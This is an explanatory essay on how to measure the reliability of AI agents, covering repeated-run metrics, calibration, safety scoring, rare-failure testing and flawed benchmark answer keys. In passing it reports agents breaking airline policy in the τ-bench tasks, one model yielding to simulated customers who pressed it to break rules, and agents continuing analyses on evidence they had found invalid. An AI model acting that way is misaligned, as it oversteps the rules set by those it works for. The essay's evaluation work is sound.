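One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in one harness. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, like agent B, these would have been about 88% and 0.5%. If it had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, like agent A, both would have been 34.4%. DeepSWE-preview fell between the two, with some tasks it could nearly always solve, some it could almost never solve, and many in between.

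*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in stronger agents. Its 284 tasks involve answering questions about a program's code, writing tests for it and reorganising it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each in its developer's own harness, succeeded in 43% and 42% of runs, but each solved only 29% of the tasks in all three runs. In a minimal harness, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 38% of runs and solved 28.9% of tasks every time. OpenAI's harness therefore added more than five points to the average but almost nothing to the share of tasks solved every time. Each average has a margin of error of about three points, so this comparison is only suggestive.

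More runs don't remove every kind of uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu separate the luck of individual runs from the differences between tasks. For a test with M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate, a measure of how far it is likely to stray from the true one, is

V/M + W/(M × N)

Here V is the variance in true success probability from task to task, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. Agent A has V = 0.09 and W = 0, and agent B has V = 0 and W = 0.09. With one run per task, the total is 0.09/M for both, so even the uncertainty of the score doesn't distinguish the two agents.

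Milletarì and Kundu illustrate a common mistake with simulated data for 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would put the true success rate for this kind of work between about 43% and 53%. The correct calculation gives a range of about 34% to 63%. A company that tests an agent this way learns a lot about those 20 tasks, but still has only 20 examples of its work. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of that work, and more runs can't correct for a poor selection.

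### Averages over different kinds of task

An average success rate can hide large differences between types of task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A manager who relied on the 46% average would check the monitoring too much and the serving code too little.

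*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger contrast in industrial quality control. Its agents analysed factory data in several steps, and a check before each step showed whether the next analysis would be valid. For example, comparing the output of two machines is pointless if the measuring instrument is too imprecise to tell them apart. The researchers built pairs of cases at the same point in the same job, changing only the data so that the agent should continue in one case and stop or change course in the other.

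Across 13 models, the agents chose correctly in 92% of the matched cases where they should continue and in 19% of those where they should not. They often calculated the check correctly but continued anyway. Only 52 of the 300 decisions in the benchmark called for stopping or changing course, so an overall average would mostly reflect the agents' success at continuing.

The 19% probably overstates the practical problem, because the scoring counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's final report ignores the result. Experts who read a sample of reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them choose correctly in these cases. The top-ranked agent's rate of correct choices rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct decisions to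 continue fell from 82% to 67%.

An improved average can also hide tasks that got worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after extra training on business tasks such as bookings and bank support. Its average rose in all five areas of business, but its observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks. Some of those drops are due to chance, but a company that depends on the affected tasks could be worse off after the upgrade.

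In the same comparison, training raised the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 but barely changed pass@5 and pass@20. The model became more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but learned to do few new ones.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure these differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds in a simulated database. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors.

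They ran each task five times under normal conditions and then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
- Software made tool calls run into simulated faults, such as time-outs, with a probability of 20%.
- Data arrived in a different format, for example with "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".

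After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity. The researchers calculated twelve measures, in four groups, from all this data.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
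| Robustness | Success rate with tool faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, each divided by the normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, all based on the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and the severity of any violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the 24 months, success rates on the benchmarks rose steadily, but the overall score improved only a little, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent has a limited set of possible actions, than on the open web. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, warns against relying on a reliability score from a single benchmark,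 since the same agent can score substantially differently on the two benchmarks.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Tool faults and changed formats had little effect on most models. Reworded instructions had a larger effect. Several models did markedly worse on GAIA, though most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench.

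Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The way consistency is measured may also explain the result. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64, the same as agent B, because it fails regularly. If its success rate rises to 50%, its consistency falls to 0. The researchers similarly think low success rates may explain why some models appear more consistent on hard tasks. Part of the flat trend in reliability could have the same cause, so the consistency scores are most useful for comparing models with similar success rates.

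### Confidence and the ability to spot failures

An agent's stated confidence is useful to its owner if it shows which answers need checking. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

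An agent can be perfectly calibrated without any discrimination. Suppose a refund agent is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every decision. It is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk with time to check only some of the decisions has no way to choose which ones to check. Another agent is also right 90% of the time, but it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is slightly worse, but the clerk can catch every mistake by checking the 10% of decisions with low confidence.

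The Brier score combines both qualities. The researchers' version is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first refund agent scores 0.91 and the second 0.99. The first score seems good even though the agent cannot identify any of its own mistakes, so a buyer also needs to see discrimination separately. A high success rate also raises the score. An agent that always reports its true average success rate as its confidence would score 0.75 if it were right half the time.

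In the study, calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Even the improvement on τ-bench had little practical value for most models. When the researchers kept only each agent's most confident answers, the success rate hardly rose, except for modest gains with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. A company planning to send an agent's least confident decisions to a clerk would need to test whether that catches more mistakes than sending decisions at random.

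### Why safety has its own score

The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. The *Methodology* page gives another reason, that breaking a rule is a different kind of problem from failing to complete a task.

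The safety score is 1 minus a penalty, which is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the most serious. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks and commits no other violations therefore scores 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those disasters would lower the total by only 0.0025.

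Keeping the score separate does not fully solve this problem. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 equals 0.01 × 1. The formula counts one destroyed database the same as four minor violations, which few companies would accept. To tell these agents apart, a buyer has to look at how often violations occur and how severe they are, and preferably at the worst cases.

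The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They tested only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and others might reasonably choose different measures. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. A language model judged the safety violations, and the researchers have not yet checked its judgments against people's. There are also so few airline tasks that each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of a model's score on τ-bench. The general pattern across 15 models is better supported than any small difference between two of them.

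### Whether greater capability makes these measures unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a perfect model would also be reliable, since it would succeed every time and could truthfully report complete confidence. They also expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

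Harder benchmarks matter little to a company whose agent does the same job every year. Suppose agent B improves until it decides every kind of refund request correctly 99.9% of the time. Its pass^8 is then 0.992. An agent with the same average that always fails on one rare kind of request, and never on any other, would have a pass^8 of 0.999. The difference hardly matters over eight repetitions. But over 1,000 repetitions of the same request, the improved agent B has only a 37% chance of making no mistake, while the other agent's chance is still 99.9%. Whether the average is enough therefore depends on how often the job repeats as well as on how capable the agent is.

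Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, shows that models with high average scores can still answer inconsistently. The five best models scored at least ten points lower when they had to be right every time than on a single try, even though they were among the most capable models available in November 2026.

The objection is partly right. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, newer and more capable models had better calibration, broke fewer rules and became moderately more reliable on the airline tasks. But the company needs to know where the remaining failures are to decide what to check, and greater capability does not provide that information.

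### When variation is useful

Variation can help if someone can check the results and keep the best one. Agent A will never decide the tenth kind of request correctly, while agent B almost certainly succeeds at least once in eight attempts. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of solved tasks by up to 24.9 percentage points. Reducing randomness can make an agent worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, where its scores still varied from run to run.

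The benefit depends on the quality of the check, because pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if no one could tell which attempt was right. Suppose a clerk accepts every correct draft, rejects four out of five wrong ones, and asks the agent to try again after each rejection. About 2% of the drafts she accepts from agent B are wrong, compared with 32% for an agent that is right only 30% of the time. Agent A always gets its tenth kind of request wrong, so there is an 83% chance that she will have accepted a wrong draft by the eighth attempt. These figures assume that the clerk's judgments are independent, but in practice the same convincing mistake might get past her every time.

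Automatic tests are often the easiest way to check code, but they miss many problems. In Raghavendra and colleagues' tasks on reorganising code, every model passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time, but the models met the essential quality requirements, such as removing code that was no longer needed, about 15 to 40 percentage points less often. A company that kept the first version to pass its tests would therefore accept a lot of unfinished work.

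Repeated attempts also take time and money, and they are safe only if a failed attempt does no harm. A coding agent can work on a copy of the program, and the company can discard the copy if the result is bad. An agent that pays refunds directly could send the customer money on every attempt.

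## How much testing it takes to show that failure is rare

An agent can pass every test and still fail too often in use. If the refund agent's true failure rate were one in 200, it would still have a 61% chance of deciding all 100 requests in a test correctly. A perfect score on that test would rule out only higher failure rates.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If it passes all n, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

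Even a perfect score on the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used would not rule out a substantial failure rate. An agent that answered all 165 GAIA questions correctly could still fail up to 1.8% of the time, and one that completed all 26 airline tasks could fail up to about 11% of the time. In a month with 1,000 similar requests, those rates would mean 18 and about 110 wrong decisions. The true rates may be far lower, but the benchmarks have too few tasks to show it.

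| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tasks needed | Time to receive that many requests, at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250 years |

A company can test faster than this by replaying old requests or inventing new ones, but somebody has to work out the right decision for each, and invented requests may differ from real ones. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists what a valid test requires, even for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The tests must be a random sample from the operational profile, the test environment must match the real one, and the rule that separates success from failure must be correct.

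They also call the number of tests needed once failures appear "astronomical", which seems too strong at this level. With one failure in n tasks, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000. It takes more if the company changes the agent in response to the failure, because the earlier successes then belong to a different system.

### Why repeating the same tasks helps less than it seems

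An agent that cancels a booking correctly once will probably cancel the same booking correctly again, so repeating a task adds little evidence about requests outside the test. If an agent succeeded in all 130 runs of the 26 airline tasks, five per task, we therefore couldn't use the rule of three to put its failure rate on other requests below 2.3%.

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average. For n tasks with K runs each, it is

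nK / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 if the agent is equally likely to fail every task, like agent B in the previous section, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at a given task, like agent A. With r = 0.8, the 130 runs have an effective sample size of 130/4.2, or about 31, and the bound is about 10%. Running each task 100 times would raise the effective sample size only to 32, while running 130 different tasks once each would raise it to 130.

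The formula follows from the variance that Milletarì and Kundu calculate. If V is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task, the average success rate has variance (V + W/K)/n. An average of m independent runs has variance (V + W)/m. The effective sample size is the value of m that makes these two variances equal, written in terms of r = V/(V + W).

A perfect score gives no information about r, because estimating r requires some failures. The tester has to take a value from tests in which similar agents failed, or make the safer assumption that r is 1 and count only the 26 tasks. Combining this formula with the rule of three gives only an approximate result, because the formula describes the precision of an average rather than the chance of seeing no failures.

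### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software was safe enough for uses such as flight control. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

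Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators require a catastrophic failure of a commercial aircraft to be unlikely to happen even once in the combined life of all aircraft of its type. Those aircraft may make up to a billion flights, which implies a failure rate of about one in a billion per hour. Showing this by testing would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies of the system running at once, it would take more than a century.

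Butler and Finelli considered two ways to shorten the test and found that neither would shorten it enough. Engineers could fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. But the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear, so confirming a very low failure rate still needs an impractical amount of testing. Engineers could also write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But showing that the failures are independent enough would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

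Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after a failure-free test. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at first, then after n successes, the chance that the next m tasks also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. A company that wanted a 95% chance of making no mistakes in its next 1,000 refund decisions would first need about 19,000 correct ones in a row. Anyone that confident after a much shorter test must have had good reasons for confidence before it started.

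AI agents may be easier to test than flight software. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and a short task may take only seconds, so three million runs may be practical. That can be enough to demonstrate a modest failure rate, but the company would still need three million different realistic tasks and a way to check the results. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take a thousand times as many runs.

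### How many miles a self-driving car must drive

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

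That calculation assumes no deaths, which is unrealistic for a car that is only somewhat safer than a human driver. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% lower than the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing the difference, and its software would have changed many times by then.

Counting decisions instead of miles would not make the test shorter. The online essay *Humans are very reliable agents* supposes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which works out to one fatal mistake in about 10 billion decisions. Each mile then counts as 100 trials, but the failure rate that the test must rule out is 100 times lower. Several readers of the essay objected that a driver can correct most bad decisions with the next one, so a fatal crash seldom comes from a single mistake.

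Data from driverless taxis have since provided part of the answer. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in a study by the taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths. But at the fatality rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would have been weak evidence about fatal crashes.

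If the same kinds of crash cause both injuries and deaths, the injury data indicate that automated cars probably have a lower death rate. The data would be misleading if the cars avoided most ordinary collisions but had a rare fault that was usually fatal. Most AI agents present a similar problem, because their owners can measure frequent small errors long before they can measure disasters.

### When the answer key is wrong

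More tasks don't help if the scoring is wrong. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are incorrect, a perfect agent will score about 95%. An agent that makes real mistakes could get the same score by matching some of the wrong answers, however many questions the benchmark has.

τ-bench, the benchmark that contains the airline tasks, had a much higher rate of errors. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, list corrections to 24 of its 50 airline tasks and estimate that the flaws limited scores to about 70%. In one task, a passenger complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. An agent that followed the policy failed the task, and one that broke it could pass.

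Cuadron and colleagues also added missing details to the instructions, then compared three models on the old and new versions. GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving it from last place to first, so a buyer who used the original scores would have chosen the wrong model for these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1%, while an open-weight model from Alibaba gained only nine points.

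*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separately audited the same tasks and found flaws in 25 of them. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents consistently passed only about 2% of the flawed tasks.

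The audit started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse. This is an efficient way to find answer keys that reject correct work. It is less likely to find keys that accept bad work, because agents pass those tasks and nobody checks them. Removing flawed tasks also leaves fewer tasks for measuring the failure rate. A perfect score on 50 tasks puts the failure rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, but on 25 tasks the bound rises to about 11%.

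Careful preparation doesn't always prevent these errors. BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread errors in one of BIRD's test sets. Stanford (2025) describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". In another of its examples, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after corrections.

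Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to remove this obstacle. They took questions from fifteen benchmarks that researchers had mostly stopped using because models scored so highly on them. Several leading models answered each question, and the researchers inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. Like the airline audit, this method misses any question on which every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

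On most of the benchmarks, errors in the questions or answer keys explained more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest were real. On most tasks, no model available in January 2025 got everything right, although some questions were at primary-school level. Some mistakes followed a pattern, such as when several models were asked which of two events came second and named the first one more than 85% of the time. People had missed such weaknesses because they assumed that the last few errors on the old benchmarks were faults in the test.

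The cleaned sets contain between 100 and 274 questions. By the rule of three, a perfect score would put the failure rate below 3% on the smallest set and below 1.1% on the largest. Cleaning makes a perfect score possible and meaningful, but a company that has to show a lower failure rate still needs many more questions.

### Why SPAR-H has a lower limit

Human reliability analysts face a similar problem when they calculate very small probabilities. Whaley and colleagues recommend that no single human error probability (HEP) in SPAR-H be lower than 0.00001. They give the example of heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An analyst can safely ignore that risk if the calculated HEP is between 0.0001 and 0.01. But if the HEP is one in a million, the operator is about as likely to die of a heart attack during an hour's work as to make the error,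 so the calculation has left out about half the risk.

Heart attacks are only one of an endless number of unlikely events that could stop an operator from acting. The smaller the calculated HEP, the more of these events matter, and below some point the result depends mainly on what the analyst left out of the model.

Practitioners disagree about how strictly to apply such limits. The NRC's 2005 guidance suggested a similar minimum for the combined probability of several human errors in one accident. Presley, Parry and colleagues report in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (2016) that analysts often treated this as an absolute rule, although the NRC may have meant it as a prompt to look for overlooked causes. A minimum keeps analysts from dropping important accidents because they wrongly assumed that errors were independent. But it can give the same probability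 to an accident with two chances of recovery and one with five, and it doesn't show the plant's owner what to improve.

It can also count the same event twice. Suppose two accident sequences both receive the minimum of 10^−5 because one heart attack could cause either. The model adds the two values to get 2 × 10^−5, even though the heart attack happens only once.

The number 10^−5 comes from judgments about people in control rooms and has no special meaning for AI, but the reasoning still applies. Suppose tests somehow showed that a refund agent makes a wrong decision only once in ten million requests. If the customer database returns the wrong person's record once in 100,000 requests, and the agent acts on it, the real failure rate is about 100 times the rate found in the tests. Errors could also arise if the supplier replaces the model with a new version or an employee uploads an outdated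 policy.

Anyone who claims a very low failure rate for an agent should therefore list such causes and estimate how often each occurs. The claimed rate can't be lower than the estimated rate of the most frequent cause. A floor is most useful here as a reason to check the analysis again, which is how Presley and colleagues describe the original guidance.

### Ways past the limit

**Extrapolating from the riskiest queries.** In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test query's probability of producing a harmful response, even when it was tiny. They then measured how the highest probability grew with the number of queries and extended the trend to larger numbers. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the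 risk keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of a million would have a 1% chance.

The researchers' forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method gets far more information from each query than counting failures does, but it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that the trend continues. A new kind of request, or a fault that only one unusual phrase triggers, would violate these assumptions. The method is also harder to apply to an agent whose failures depend on a long series of actions and replies from other software.

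Testers can search for failures deliberately by concentrating on the requests most likely to cause trouble. Suppose 1% of refund requests involve two currencies. If testers try 300 of these and the agent decides all 300 correctly, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%, so they add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample would need about 30,000 requests to include 300 of this kind. Finding no failures this way is good evidence that failure is rare only if the testers know how common each kind of request is and haven't missed a dangerous kind.

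Work by Cuadron and colleagues suggests focusing on steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking, rather than steps that only gather information. Changes made up 14% to 18% of all steps. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing change reduced the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 19% for information-gathering steps. Part of this difference arises because the test largely grades the final state of the database. But changes are also the steps that can do lasting damage outside a test.

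Records of each run can also reveal failures that the score doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues had language models read the records of tasks in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Kirgis and colleagues recommend accepting some false alarms when searching for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a database, to avoid missing a real case, since people can check the few cases that are flagged.

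**Releasing in stages.** A company can start with a small number of users and expand as evidence accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this might work for aircraft software. The whole fleet may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft flying in the first year may need only 100,000. If engineers already have strong evidence that the design is sound, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough to start, and each year's flights would then provide evidence to support a larger fleet the next year.

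This assumes that the future will resemble the past, that someone notices failures, and that early failures are tolerable. The refund agent's failures are hard to notice because customers who receive money by mistake rarely report it. If a clerk checks 3,000 live decisions and finds no mistakes, the company can put the failure rate below 0.1%, but 3,000 decisions without a complaint are much weaker evidence. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, objects that staged release puts the first users at greater risk when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that staged release needs strong evidence from the start.

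In aviation, investigators study each failure and regulators can order a correction to the whole fleet, which makes flying safer over time. But retraining an AI model to correct a failure can create new failures elsewhere, so its successes before the update are only partial evidence about the new version.

Before testing a system, aircraft engineers examine how it works and check its design and code, so they have good reason to expect few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults. If it runs for n hours without a failure, they can expect it to run for another 10n without one. The chance of a failure in those 10n hours is below 4%, even if any remaining fault has the failure rate that makes this chance highest.

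Most of this confidence comes from the engineers' belief, before any testing, that the chance of a fault was only 5%. If they had been only 50% confident that the system had no faults, the same test would leave a chance of failure of up to 40%. The method therefore depends on the initial confidence being justified, which the test can barely check.

For current AI models, that assumption is hard to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to rule out faults, and most agents fail often enough in tests to show that they have some. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend gathering the strongest evidence for simpler software around the model. For example, engineers can examine and test a few lines of code that block any refund above $200. The agent may still make wrong decisions, but the company has good grounds for saying that no single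 mistake will cost more than $200.

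## How working conditions change an AI system's failure rate

A failure rate from a test applies only to the conditions of that test. A refund agent that fails on 1% of tidy, complete requests may fail far more often when customers leave out their order numbers. Human reliability analysts adjust for such conditions with performance shaping factors. Companies can do the same for AI agents, and they can often run the agent under each condition and count the failures instead of taking a multiplier from a table.

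### Counting failures instead of successes

Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 99% to 97% when customers write in a hurry. Its failure rate has tripled, so a company with 1,000 requests a month now has 30 wrong decisions instead of 10. Yet the new success rate divided by the old one is 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their robustness scores as ratios of this kind, so a score close to 1 can hide a large rise in failures if the agent rarely failed to begin with.

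The failure ratio, 3 in this example, is the failure rate under a condition divided by the normal failure rate. It plays the same role as a multiplier in SPAR-H. Its weakness is that the normal failure rate limits how high it can go. An agent that normally fails half the time can't have a ratio above 2, so ratios from weak agents tend to look small.

### Two studies of changed conditions

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen by clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers web browsers, office programs and other ordinary software. Each agent attempted every task three times under normal conditions and again after the researchers changed the instructions, the look of the screen or the feedback.

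*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of connecting an agent to business software. A terminal agent writes commands that go straight to the software's programming interface. A web agent uses the same web pages as a human employee. A tool-use agent chooses from a fixed list of operations, such as "create incident". The researchers, most of whom work at the software company ServiceNow, built each type of agent with the same four models. They gave the agents 729 tasks on ServiceNow's own platform, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext.

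The table converts some of their success rates into failure rates.

| Condition | Nearest human factor | Agent and tasks | Failure rate without and with the condition | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Procedures | GPT-5, OSWorld | 31.9%, 42.4% | 1.3 |
| No explanation after a failed attempt | Procedures | Kimi 2.5, OSWorld | 27.3%, 37.7% | 1.4 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | Ergonomics | Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 29.8%, 32.5% | 1.1 |
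| Narrow set of tools | Ergonomics | Claude Opus 4.6, 444 business tasks | 21.2%, 40.0% | 1.9 |
| Misleading reply from the software | Ergonomics | Four models, 10 ServiceNow tasks | 5%, 100% | 20 |
| Unsuitable documentation | Procedures | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 330 ServiceNow tasks | 26.4%, 32.7% | 1.2 |

These ratios are hard to apply to a more reliable agent. Suppose a refund agent fails on 1% of clear requests. If unclear instructions multiply the failure rate by the same factor as for GPT-5, it rises to 1.3%. If they multiply the odds of failure, as SPAR-H's correction does, it rises to 1.6%. If they add 10.5 percentage points, as they did for GPT-5, it rises to 11.5%. The OSWorld results can't show which of these calculations is right, so the company deploying the agent would have to test it.

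### Instructions and missing information

To measure the effect of unclear instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's task descriptions to spell out what counted as success. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The average rose less for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70.2% to 73.1%) and Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (50.8% to 55.5%).

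The missing details came from the program that grades the tasks. Part of the effect therefore comes from OSWorld's instructions, which sometimes allow several reasonable results when the grader accepts only one. Something similar happens at work when a manager wants a particular result but doesn't say so. But no company has a grading program that lists everything its customers forgot to say, so better wording would probably help less in practice.

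A second experiment tested giving agents the missing information after they failed. They could retry a failed task up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a language model that played the user and pointed out how the result differed from what the user wanted. Feedback raised success rates from 64.5% to 73.0% for GPT-5, from 73.2% to 77.4% for Claude and from 62.3% to 72.7% for Kimi. The retry limit was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the information in the feedback. GPT-5 also did better with one clear instruction at the start than with five unexplained retries.

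*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes how a language model often settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous request without asking for clarification. The resulting mistake looks like bad reasoning, although the fault lies in the request. Wording also affected performance in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, where most models handled tool faults better than reworded instructions.

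### Screens, tools and records

Changes that make no difference to the task can still cause failures. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered the appearance of the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. This drop probably understates the effect, because one of the three runs behind the 67.5% figure used the ordinary screen. If that run was typical, Claude failed about 34% of the time on the altered screens, compared with 30% normally. GPT-5's drop of 1.5 points could be due to chance, and Kimi's results barely changed.

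The researchers also tried to remove randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software that does the arithmetic in the same order regardless of how busy the hardware is. Two improved and the third got worse, but none became fully consistent. One of the three, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 29.0% of runs but completed only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining variation probably came from the computer the agents were operating, where a window may open slightly later in one run than in another.

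**Missing tools.** A missing tool can make a task impossible. The tool-use agents had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 tasks on the ServiceNow platform, and with Claude Opus 4.6 they completed 16.1% of all 330. Bechard and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on 444 tasks across the three platforms that all three types of agent had a suitable way to carry out. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 60.0% of these as a tool-use agent and 78.8% as a terminal agent.

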